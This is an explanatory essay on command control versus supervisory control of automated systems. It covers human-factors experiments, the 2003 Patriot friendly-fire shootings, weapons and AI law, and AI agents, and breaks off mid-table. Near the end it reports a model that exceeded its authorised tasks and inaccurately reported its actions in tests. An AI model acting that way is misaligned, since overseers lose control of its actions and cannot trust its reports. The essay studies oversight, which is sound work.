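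Endsley and Kiris had suggested that a medium level of automation might be best, because it would reduce people's workload while keeping them involved in the task. The meta-analysis found no level below which automation helped without drawbacks. The drawbacks seemed to increase sharply when a system went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six, because the others did not test a breakdown, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

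If the jump is real, it favours command control, because the human has to understand the situation well enough to choose each task. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments varied how much help people got with a decision and did not compare the two forms of control.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They hold that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students and only three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues found the same pattern among experts, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

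Some evidence also suggests that people need not perform worse with automation than with manual control. National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), from the proceedings of a workshop on unmanned aircraft, summarises a limited experiment that Mary Cummings described there. Supervisory control in the broad sense helped under normal conditions. In a simulated accident, it could slow people down, but they did no worse than with manual control.

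### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports that the Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while operators monitored it in a fully automatic mode. The study also reports an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the war that began in 2003, and attributes them to the system misclassifying what it had detected.

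On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, checked for the radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired in self-defence.

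The people who fired on the Tornado made the decision within a minute, believing that a missile was heading for them, so boredom is a poor explanation. The machine's classification was wrong, and the only other evidence they had, the missing radio reply, seemed to support it. The operators at Three Mile Island also had a second measurement, but it did not lead them to doubt the first. Requiring human approval did little to protect the Tornado, because the human who decided to fire relied on the machine's classification.

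Hawley and colleagues see a wider problem. Automation had turned the crews from operators of air-defence weapons into supervisors, which puts both situation awareness and skill at risk. The researchers write that in air defence, as in many other fields, there was no good understanding of what a supervisor's job consists of or how to prepare people for it. A crew that knew better which aircraft were returning home might have questioned the classification, although it had only a minute to do so.

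Patriot operators can also switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode when they face ballistic missiles. The speed of the threat is a reason to switch, but it also leaves operators less time to notice that the target is not a missile.

### Judging a long series

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described in detail in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007). Participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to attack it.

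In one version, a computer listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. In three others, it recommended an answer by ranking all the pairings, showing its top three or showing only its top one. The computer was right 80 per cent of the time in some conditions and 60 per cent in others.

Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When the computer was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in all three versions that gave recommendations, but not in the version that only supplied facts. The drop was larger when the computer was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues explain that people rely more on a machine that is seldom wrong, and so are more likely to follow it when it is wrong. An earlier experiment by Crocoll and Coury on identifying aircraft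 also found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information.

It is reasonable to follow advice that is right four times in five, especially under time pressure. But an approver who does so is least useful when the machine makes a mistake, which is when approval is supposed to help.

With practice, approving requests can become a habit that involves no judgement. Most computer users have clicked "OK" on a message and then wondered what it said. Dismissing warnings can become just as automatic. In many hospitals, doctors override well over half of the drug-safety alerts from their prescribing software. They are often right to do so, because they chose the drug combination deliberately, but this also accustoms them to dismissing the few alerts that matter.

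Approvers can also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting something correct. Let p be the share of the machine's proposals that are right, b the chance that a person catches a wrong one and replaces it with a right one, and a the chance that they replace a right one with a wrong one. The share of correct outcomes is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose a person catches 70 per cent of the machine's mistakes but also overrules 10 per cent of its correct proposals.

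| Machine's proposals that are right | Correct outcomes without an approver | Correct outcomes with the approver |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 89.8 per cent |

A supervisor who greatly improves the results of a poor machine can make those of a good one worse. To improve on a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, the supervisor must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong proposal as a right one. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the supervisor must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

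This treats every error as equally bad. If the machine's mistake would kill someone and a needless refusal only causes a delay of a few minutes, even the approver in the last row may be worth having. With these figures, that approver is worth having if the machine's errors are more than about 14 times as bad as the approver's.

Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

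### Consent and exception

Under management by consent (human in the loop), a machine carries out a proposed action only if the human approves it, so it waits if the human does not respond. Under management by exception (human on the loop), it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action.

Experiments that compare supervisory control with command control test what difference it makes whether the human's silence counts as rejecting or approving the machine's proposal. They do not test command control as such, because the machine proposes the action in all of them, whereas in command control the human thinks of the order and gives it.

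Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control for people directing up to four simulated unmanned aircraft. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) reports that management by consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best performance and situation awareness. Results for management by exception were mixed, and a follow-up study by the same group found no difference.

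Cummings and Mitchell report signs of automation bias under management by exception in their drone experiment. One kind of computer support fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the shot, but the operator was still responsible for deciding whether each shot was appropriate. Only three people used that support, so the result is tentative.

An experiment with professional pilots also supports keeping a human step in the sequence. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they made the final decision to release the weapon than under full automation, possibly because having to make that decision keeps people engaged with the steps before it.

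Not all the evidence supports this. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reviews research in which simulated robots met pedestrians and had to choose a response that fitted the rules of engagement. Under consent, the robot always stopped, suggested a response and waited for approval. Under exception, it carried out its choice unless the operator overrode it. In a third condition, it acted alone. Its choices were right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

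Management by exception gave significantly better results overall than either management by consent or full autonomy. When the robot was usually right, operators under exception mostly let it act, and lost little accuracy compared with full autonomy. When it was often wrong, they overrode it. Operators under consent more often replaced a reliable robot's correct choice with a wrong one. They also trusted consent more than full autonomy, although they performed worse with it.

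The formula for approvers may explain why the studies disagree. Asking for a decision every time gives people more opportunities to overrule a correct proposal, which matters most when the machine is reliable. Under management by exception, a vague doubt may not be enough to make someone act, so fewer correct proposals are rejected, but more wrong ones may also get through. Which arrangement works better should therefore depend on how reliable the machine is and which mistake does more harm. Management by consent also makes sense only where waiting is safe, as it is for a robot that stops for a pedestrian but may not be for a missile defence system, which may respond too late.

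Another experiment reviewed by Barnes and colleagues comes closer to command control, because people made a judgement instead of approving one. Robots drove through a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city and had to stop for significant objects, identify them and choose a response. Operators who did everything themselves got the first step right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the automated system. In a shared arrangement, the machine spotted the object, the human identified it and the machine chose the response. This arrangement did better on the last two steps than either the human or the machine alone, except when the operator was very busy.

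### Showing what the controller is trying to do

Someone steering a car by hand knows what they are trying to do and feels how hard they are turning the wheel. A supervisor usually sees only the target and the result. Seeing the controller's effort as well can partly make up for this. It can help the supervisor detect faults, as heater power did for the tank of oil, and identify which target the controller is pursuing.

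With the proportional controller from earlier, the tank's heater runs at 60 per cent power plus 4 per cent for every degree of error. If the oil is at 60 degrees and the heater is at 100 per cent, the set point must be 60 + (100 − 60)/4 = 70 degrees. A supervisor who believes the set point is 60 can discover the discrepancy before the temperature changes.

Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, make the same calculation for a cursor that follows a moving target. In their simulation, adding the controller's command to what the supervisor could see reduced the error in estimating the target by about 30 per cent. They then tested whether people benefit from feeling the command through their hands.

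Ten participants, acting as supervisors, watched three moving targets and a cursor, and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. A human operator behind a screen stood in for the automation and steered the cursor with a joystick. In one condition, participants rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the operator's. In another, they only watched this joystick move, and in the third it stayed still. Each trial lasted 90 seconds.

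| Access to the operator's command | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay in noticing a switch | Operator's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 per cent | 0.61 seconds | 1.15 |
| Seen | 84.7 per cent | 0.56 seconds | 1.57 |
| Felt | 88.3 per cent | 0.49 seconds | 1.45 |

The only significant difference in accuracy was between feeling the command and seeing it. The operator followed the targets less closely when participants watched the joystick, which made the task harder and may explain part of the difference. But the operator was most accurate when participants had no access to the command, so the experiment may understate the benefit of feeling it compared with having no access. Participants said that feeling the joystick made them more confident, while seeing it move distracted some of them. The trials were far too short to show whether the method would help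 someone who has been watching for hours.

More information does not always help. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and a software agent directed four robots to trap a moving vehicle. A display that showed how far the robots had strayed from the best solution made little difference, probably because the ordinary map already showed enough. Better displays do seem to be needed, however. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles and concluded that existing displays did not support monitoring and intervening, even for the systems of the time.

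Designers can also choose whether an alerting system tends to give false alarms or miss problems. In another experiment that Barnes and colleagues review, people scanned for targets while an agent alerted them to problems with the robots' routes. They scanned better with an agent that gave too many alerts than with one that missed problems. They could dismiss a false alert with a glance at the map, but they kept going back to the map when they could not rely on getting an alert. Other research has found that false alarms do more harm than misses, so the advantage of extra alerts probably depends on how many there are and how quickly people can check them.

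### Giving people more to do

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between operator and machine while a system is running. The machine takes over more tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns some when there is less to do. It can respond to events in the mission, the operator's performance or physical signs of strain. From simulated reconnaissance missions with several unmanned vehicles, Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that adaptive automation can improve performance and situation awareness and keep the workload balanced.

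Some critics think adaptive automation makes a system less predictable. The operator then has to keep track of which tasks are currently automated, which can lead to the kind of mode confusion that investigators considered after the Strasbourg crash. Letting the operator decide when to hand a task over or take it back is one way to reduce the risk, but an overloaded operator may not have time to do so.

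To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't possible. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn quick and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wants training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

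Airline pilots are the best-known example of training for automation. Cockpit automation helped prevent many common kinds of crash but led to new ones, which prompted a concerted effort to teach pilots about it (Casner, 2019). Most drivers of automated cars get only some extra pages in an owner's manual that few people read. The history of aviation suggests that training helps, but aircraft and procedures changed as well, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training.

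An organisation could also keep people alert by giving them more faults to find. Bainbridge warns against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted tests avoid this problem if people know that the faults were tests. Airport X-ray machines, for example, can add the image of a weapon to a picture of a harmless bag and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. An operator who reads robot reports could be sent a few false ones in the same way, as long as the software intercepts the response before it reaches a robot. The results would also let the organisation estimate how many bad reports the operator catches.

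All these remedies take time and money, and they can backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes a problem worse, from automation to training, procedures and design. Planted tests, for instance, might teach people to recognise the tests. Cook and Smallman point out that automating the monitoring of automation adds another system for someone to monitor. Better automation also gives operators less practice on the job, so Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

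## Responsibility and legal rules

When a machine hurts someone, investigators want to know who decided what, and when. Under command control, they can start from a log of orders. Under supervisory control, the machine chooses the individual acts, so investigators instead have a history of set points, which shows what people permitted.

### One injury and two kinds of record

Suppose a warehouse robot runs over a worker's foot while bringing boxes to a shelf. An operator may have ordered the trip a minute earlier, or the warehouse program may have sent the robot automatically because the stock had fallen below a target that the manager had raised a week earlier.

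For the ordered trip, the command log might show the account that sent the order, the time, the wording and the robot's reports. Investigators can ask the operator directly what she saw at 10.02. If her screen showed a worker in the aisle, she bears some responsibility. If it showed an empty aisle, they can examine the camera, the software or the worker's own movements.

A command log is not enough to determine who was at fault. It records which account gave the order, but colleagues may share an account, and it doesn't show what the operator knew unless the system also stores what her screen displayed. The log can also lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when automated systems fail, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. For example, if an operator sends 200 robots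 a shift into aisles she cannot see, the log will show her name for every accident they have.

For the automatic trip, the only relevant entry in the set-point history is the manager's change to 250. The program's records may also show that it sent the robot because the stock was at 230. In that case, the manager's change was one of the causes of the accident, because the program would not have sent the robot under the old target of 200. If the stock had been 190, the robot would have gone under either target. But even where the change was a cause, wanting 50 more boxes on a shelf is harmless, and the manager could hardly have foreseen that it would lead to a crushed foot.

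It makes more sense to ask whether someone should have intervened during the week. If the robots had braked sharply for people nine times since Monday, a supervisor ought to have noticed. A set-point history cannot show whether anyone was checking, because a supervisor who checked every day and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never looked. To tell the two apart, investigators need records of the alarms, who acknowledged them and which readings were on display at the time.

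Neither kind of record shows what a person intended. After the Strasbourg crash, investigators knew how fast the aircraft had descended but not whether the crew was wrong about the mode or the number. Recording the purpose of an order or a set point along with its value would help.

The advantage of the command log also shrinks as orders cover longer periods. For "Keep the shelves full until the end of the month", the log records who gave the order and when, but three weeks later that record is no more useful for explaining a particular trip than the target of 250 is.

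### Where the two forms fit in the typology

Firlej and Taeihagh drew their division between direct control and control by design from American rules on weapons and driverless cars between 2012 and 2018. They call direct control over weapons a "finger on the button" and count legal review as well as testing as control by design. They assign the roles for weapons as follows.

| Type of control | Who engages the target | Who can intervene |
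|---|---|---|
| Direct, human in the loop | Human | Human |
| Direct, human on the loop | System | Human |
| Control by design | System | System or human |

The ordered warehouse trip belongs in the first row, at least when it starts. The automatic restocking belongs in the second, provided that someone is watching and can stop the robots. Without such a person, the target set last week works much like a design decision, because the robots' behaviour on Friday depends on how well whoever set it anticipated conditions that day. Supervisory control therefore counts as direct control only while a person is actually supervising.

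Command control does not always belong in the top row either. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon whose task a human defines at the outset, but which then picks the specific target and cannot be overridden. They class it as out of the loop, although a human gave it an order. A second imaginary weapon allows a veto, but only for a very short time, and they ask whether a human controls it at all. They found no specific guidance in the American rules on how an operator should use an override.

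Control by design is also limited because nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning. Under the 2012 version of the American weapons directive, officials could also waive testing and human control over firing in cases of "urgent military operational need", which the directive did not define. Only the legal review remained compulsory in those cases.

### Meaningful human control

Many people in debates about autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what makes control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's outcomes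 lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Command control meets the tracing condition more easily because the order is recent, specific and from a particular person. But that person also has to understand the machine. If a temporary worker presses "send" because he is following a list, the log contains his name, but he does not meet the condition, though someone else might. Under supervisory control, this understanding is often spread over several people. The manager may know why the shelf needs 250 boxes but not how the robots brake, while the engineer who designed the brakes may not know that the higher target has filled the aisles with traffic.

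Tracking depends more on what the machine can sense. A robot that stops for people responds to an obvious human reason under either form of control. Set points are better at tracking reasons that the designers foresaw, because the controller responds to the variable it measures without waiting for an order. Other reasons are easier to track with short commands. If a school class visits the warehouse, for example, an operator who gives every order can wait before sending the next robot, but under supervisory control the robots keep coming until someone remembers to pause the program.

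### Control without judgement

American officials prefer to speak of human "judgment" over weapons because they consider "control" misleading and too restrictive. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US statement to a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. In it, the US argues that an operator who could control every aspect of a weapon, but only presses a button reflexively to approve the strikes it recommends, exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

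Because of automation bias, a record of human approval is weak evidence of independent human judgement, as with the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. The times in a command log can help show whether an operator exercised that judgement. If she approved 400 recommendations at two seconds each, there is reason to doubt that she weighed them, even without interviewing her.

The US statement adds that people can also exercise judgement through automation. A commander might decide, after careful thought, that a ship's gun may fire at incoming missiles for the next hour. The timing of each shot is automated, but the commander has already judged what the gun may shoot at and why. However, this judgement covers only what the commander foresaw. If the argument were taken far enough, an official could make all the decisions in an office months before a battle, and this would still count as human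 judgement.

### Giving directions in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes going some way in that direction, with safeguards. Devitt identifies three situations in which a person cannot responsibly direct a machine as it acts. There may be too many machines, as in a swarm. They may act too fast, like software that counters a cyberattack. Or they may act so slowly that nobody can stay attentive, like an underwater vehicle patrolling the deep ocean at a few knots.

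The proposed "advance control directive" is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before deploying an autonomous system, commanders would decide what it may do, without time pressure and with expert advice. They would first work with the system in exercises and simulations, which would slow down fast actions so that people could examine each decision and speed up slow ones so that people stayed engaged. For a swarm, commanders would study the varied results of many simulated missions.

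The preparation matters for moral responsibility, which Devitt takes to require that people are free to decide, have the necessary knowledge and ability, and can foresee the consequences. A commander who has watched a swarm go astray in simulated bad weather can hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable. A written directive would also improve on a set-point history alone, because it could record why people chose a limit and what they knew at the time.

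According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision of autonomous weapons while they operate, with timely intervention and deactivation. It also wants to ban those that use force against people. Its main worry is that users find it hard to anticipate and limit what such weapons will do. This difficulty is central to the proposal, because an advance directive is only as good as the foresight of the people who write it.

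The comparison with medical care directives also has weaknesses. Patients who write a directive decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander decides about other people, who have not consented. When a directive does not fit the situation, a doctor or relative at the bedside can interpret it, but a vehicle in the deep ocean may be unable to contact anyone who could interpret its instructions.

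Devitt offers a method but leaves open the legal and ethical requirements, operational limits and risk assessment that each directive would need. Her argument seems strongest for systems that can hand control back to a person in difficult moments. One of her examples is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean by itself but switches to remote operation when it has to avoid a collision.

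### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy on autonomous weapons and replaced the 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline for the update fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may since have changed.

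The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human order before each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version did not require such an order either, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The category of weapon determines what the operator can do.

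| Category | Who selects the target | Operator can override, by definition | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator, who may select a specific group | Not stated | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | System | Yes | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | System | No | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

The review requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before the forces receive it. The defensive exception covers supervised systems that engage objects rather than people to protect bases, crewed platforms and remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. For bases and crewed platforms, the exception applies only to defence against attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough to overwhelm the defence. The lighter procedure therefore applies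 to some of the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to use their veto.

The directive requires all systems to complete any attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The interface must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive thus requires some means of stopping a weapon, but does not guarantee that a person can stop every attack. For example, a drone that has lost its radio link might comply by ending the attack itself.

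Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example of an order becoming outdated before it is carried out. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would be responsible for an unlawful strike on a single tank. A command log would contain his name and the time of his approval, but that approval was for an attack on the formation.

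Operating procedures can also require stricter human control than the hardware does. Just Security describes the Altius drone, which its American maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In practice, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. An army could drop that step without changing the drone.

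Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It also wants limits on waivers. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Others fear that the update will weaken the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Gallego says the 2023 text ensures that operators can stop a weapon and that it is used only within a defined area. He warns that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved its own rules, while a House bill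 leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

The White House memorandum hints at where the update might lead. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon that never waits for an order could meet this definition, as long as a supervisor can watch it and intervene.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The overseer must also be able to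 interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires that a person be able to stop a system, but it does not require a person to order each action in advance. Software may therefore reject job applicants without anyone's approval, as long as a person can halt it and overturn the results. For this kind of system, the power to reverse a decision matters more than the power to stop the software, because stopping it does not help applicants it has already rejected.

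Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biological features are an exception. The organisation using one may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. As in management by consent, a human must act before the match has consequences. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

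The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but remote biometric identification is the only use for which it specifically requires the log to identify the people who verified a result. An investigator would therefore have something close to a command log for a mistaken face match, while the log for a rejected job application might record only what the software did and when.

Article 14 requires makers to build systems that people can oversee, but it does not ensure that anyone oversees them well. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even a person with the authority to stop a system may approve every decision if they have to review 500 an hour.

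Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

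Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules. Elsewhere, too, the law on these cars increasingly depends on what a person outside the vehicle does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, which is manual control at a distance. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, and the car continues to drive itself.

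Remote assistance resembles command control in which the machine sends the first message. For example, a car whose lane is blocked might request permission to go around. Suppose a human assistant replies that the next lane is clear, and the car hits a cyclist there. The log shows the reply and its time, but the car had its own sensors and planned its own movements. A remote driver who hit the cyclist would be responsible much as a driver behind the wheel would, but when the person only assists, responsibility may be divided among that person, the operating company and the manufacturer.

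Germany has separate rules for supervisory control and command control. A 2021 law allows cars to drive without a driver in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor need not watch the car constantly but must be able to deactivate it at any time. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor must approve before the car carries it out. The vehicle's owner must log the times of these approvals.

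Remote driving became legal on German roads in December 2025 under a separate regulation, initially for a five-year trial. The regulation treats the person at the remote controls as the driver. Remote driving goes further than requiring a human order before the system acts, because the human controls every movement.

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A vehicle is therefore not travelling autonomously if someone is watching it on a screen, ready to brake. The definition does not require anyone to give the vehicle orders or have the power to stop it. For journeys without a responsible person on board, the Act provides for licensed operators, who must detect problems and respond to them. In 2025 the government said it expected to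 bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The 2018 American federal guidance that Firlej and Taeihagh examined was voluntary and did not require a person to give the vehicle orders or be able to stop it. It said that federal rules would "no longer assume" a human driver, but some states still wanted a person to be able to take over. In California, police had nobody to ticket when a car had no driver. A state law effective 1 July 2026 lets them send the manufacturer a notice instead when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, which changes a limit for the whole fleet instead of giving an order to each car.

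Requiring a human order before every doubtful manoeuvre would create problems of its own. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. Waymo said that so many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and that some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

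## The two forms in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to a program that can act, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the harness. The model writes a request, for example to open a file, and the harness carries it out and shows the model the result. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

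Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use among customers who build on Claude, the company's family of language models.

### One repair, directed in two ways

Suppose an online bookshop charges postage twice when an order ships in two parcels. A developer prompts an agent to fix the fault, add a test for it and leave the payment code alone. The agent reads the relevant files, changes a few lines, runs the shop's tests, writes a summary and stops. This resembles command control, with the prompt as the command and the summary as the report.

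The developer could instead have the agent work through customers' complaints as they arrive. She lets it edit the checkout code but not publish its changes, limits its spending to 20 dollars a day, and gives it a file of standing instructions, such as "add a test for every repair". When the complaint about postage comes in, the agent repairs the fault without an order from her. On Friday she reviews the week's repairs and raises the spending limit to 30 dollars. This resembles supervisory control because the agent keeps working when she gives it no orders.

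The permissions and the spending limit are like the limits on the oil tank's controller, and the standing instructions are most like its set points. The same settings can apply to a single prompt, where they restrict how the agent carries out a command. Each repair in the continuous arrangement has an end, like a warehouse robot's trip to a shelf.

This mapping is an analogy. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a related one by applying Sheridan's five roles to an agent's run. A person plans and teaches by writing the task and its constraints, would monitor and intervene while the agent acts, and learns by inspecting the result. The paper uses "supervisory control" in the broad sense and does not separate the two forms.

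### Why an instruction is not a set point

A controller can maintain a set point because a sensor measures the same quantity, which lets the controller calculate the error. An instruction such as "Keep the code easy to read" doesn't specify a measurable quantity, so an agent can't calculate an error this way. Someone has to judge whether the code is readable, and usually only the agent can do so during the run.

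Some instructions come with a measurement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at the company Nuro that work overnight to improve scores on evaluation metrics. The agent can use the score to check whether a change helped, but the aim is to raise the score, not to hold it steady. The bookshop's spending limit is also measurable, but it is a maximum, and the developer would be happy if the agent spent less.

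Unlike a thermostat, which keeps its set point until somebody changes it, an agent can lose track of an instruction during a long run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed developers who had seen this happen. One said that after half an hour or an hour, an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. Another described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then made a conflicting decision hours later.

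Faults are also harder to recognise in an agent than in a heater, because software can predict how a healthy heater behaves. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) point out in *Human control of AI systems* that people who oversee foundation models (large models, including language models, trained on vast amounts of data) do not know exactly what behaviour to expect, or therefore what an anomaly would look like. Two runs of the same prompt may produce different repairs that both work.

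Permissions fit the analogy better if the harness enforces them. If the harness blocks deletions, the model cannot delete a file even if it tries, much as a cut-out switches off a heater. An instruction in the prompt not to delete files works only if the model follows it.

### A command the machine may not keep to

Short commands limit exposure only if the machine does what the command covers and then stops. A circuit breaker can hardly do anything else, but an agent chooses its own steps and might do more than the command covers.

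In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

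The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

The bookshop repair shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose the agent finds that the double charge comes from the payment code it was told to leave alone. A lazy agent might stop at the first failed test and leave the developer to find the cause. An overly persistent one might edit the payment code, fixing the postage but disobeying the command. The developer would want the agent to explain what it found and ask for permission, as McCandlish wanted his ideal remote machine to do.

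Neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports how often the model exceeded its scope. But even a low rate would matter to a developer who gives many commands, because she cannot tell from a command's wording which run will go beyond it.

### Checking what an agent reports

GPT-6.1 Astra was also less reliable at explaining what it had done, and in some tests it did not report its actions accurately. This is a serious fault under command control, because the person bases the next order on the agent's report.

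A circuit breaker's operator can check its reported state against a separate current meter, but an AI agent's summary comes from the same model that did the work. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary of a long run can leave out the decisive step, and that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, checks and statement of confidence used to justify its work.

The bookshop's developer can check the summary against evidence that does not depend on what the agent writes about itself.

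| Statement in the summary | Independent check | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
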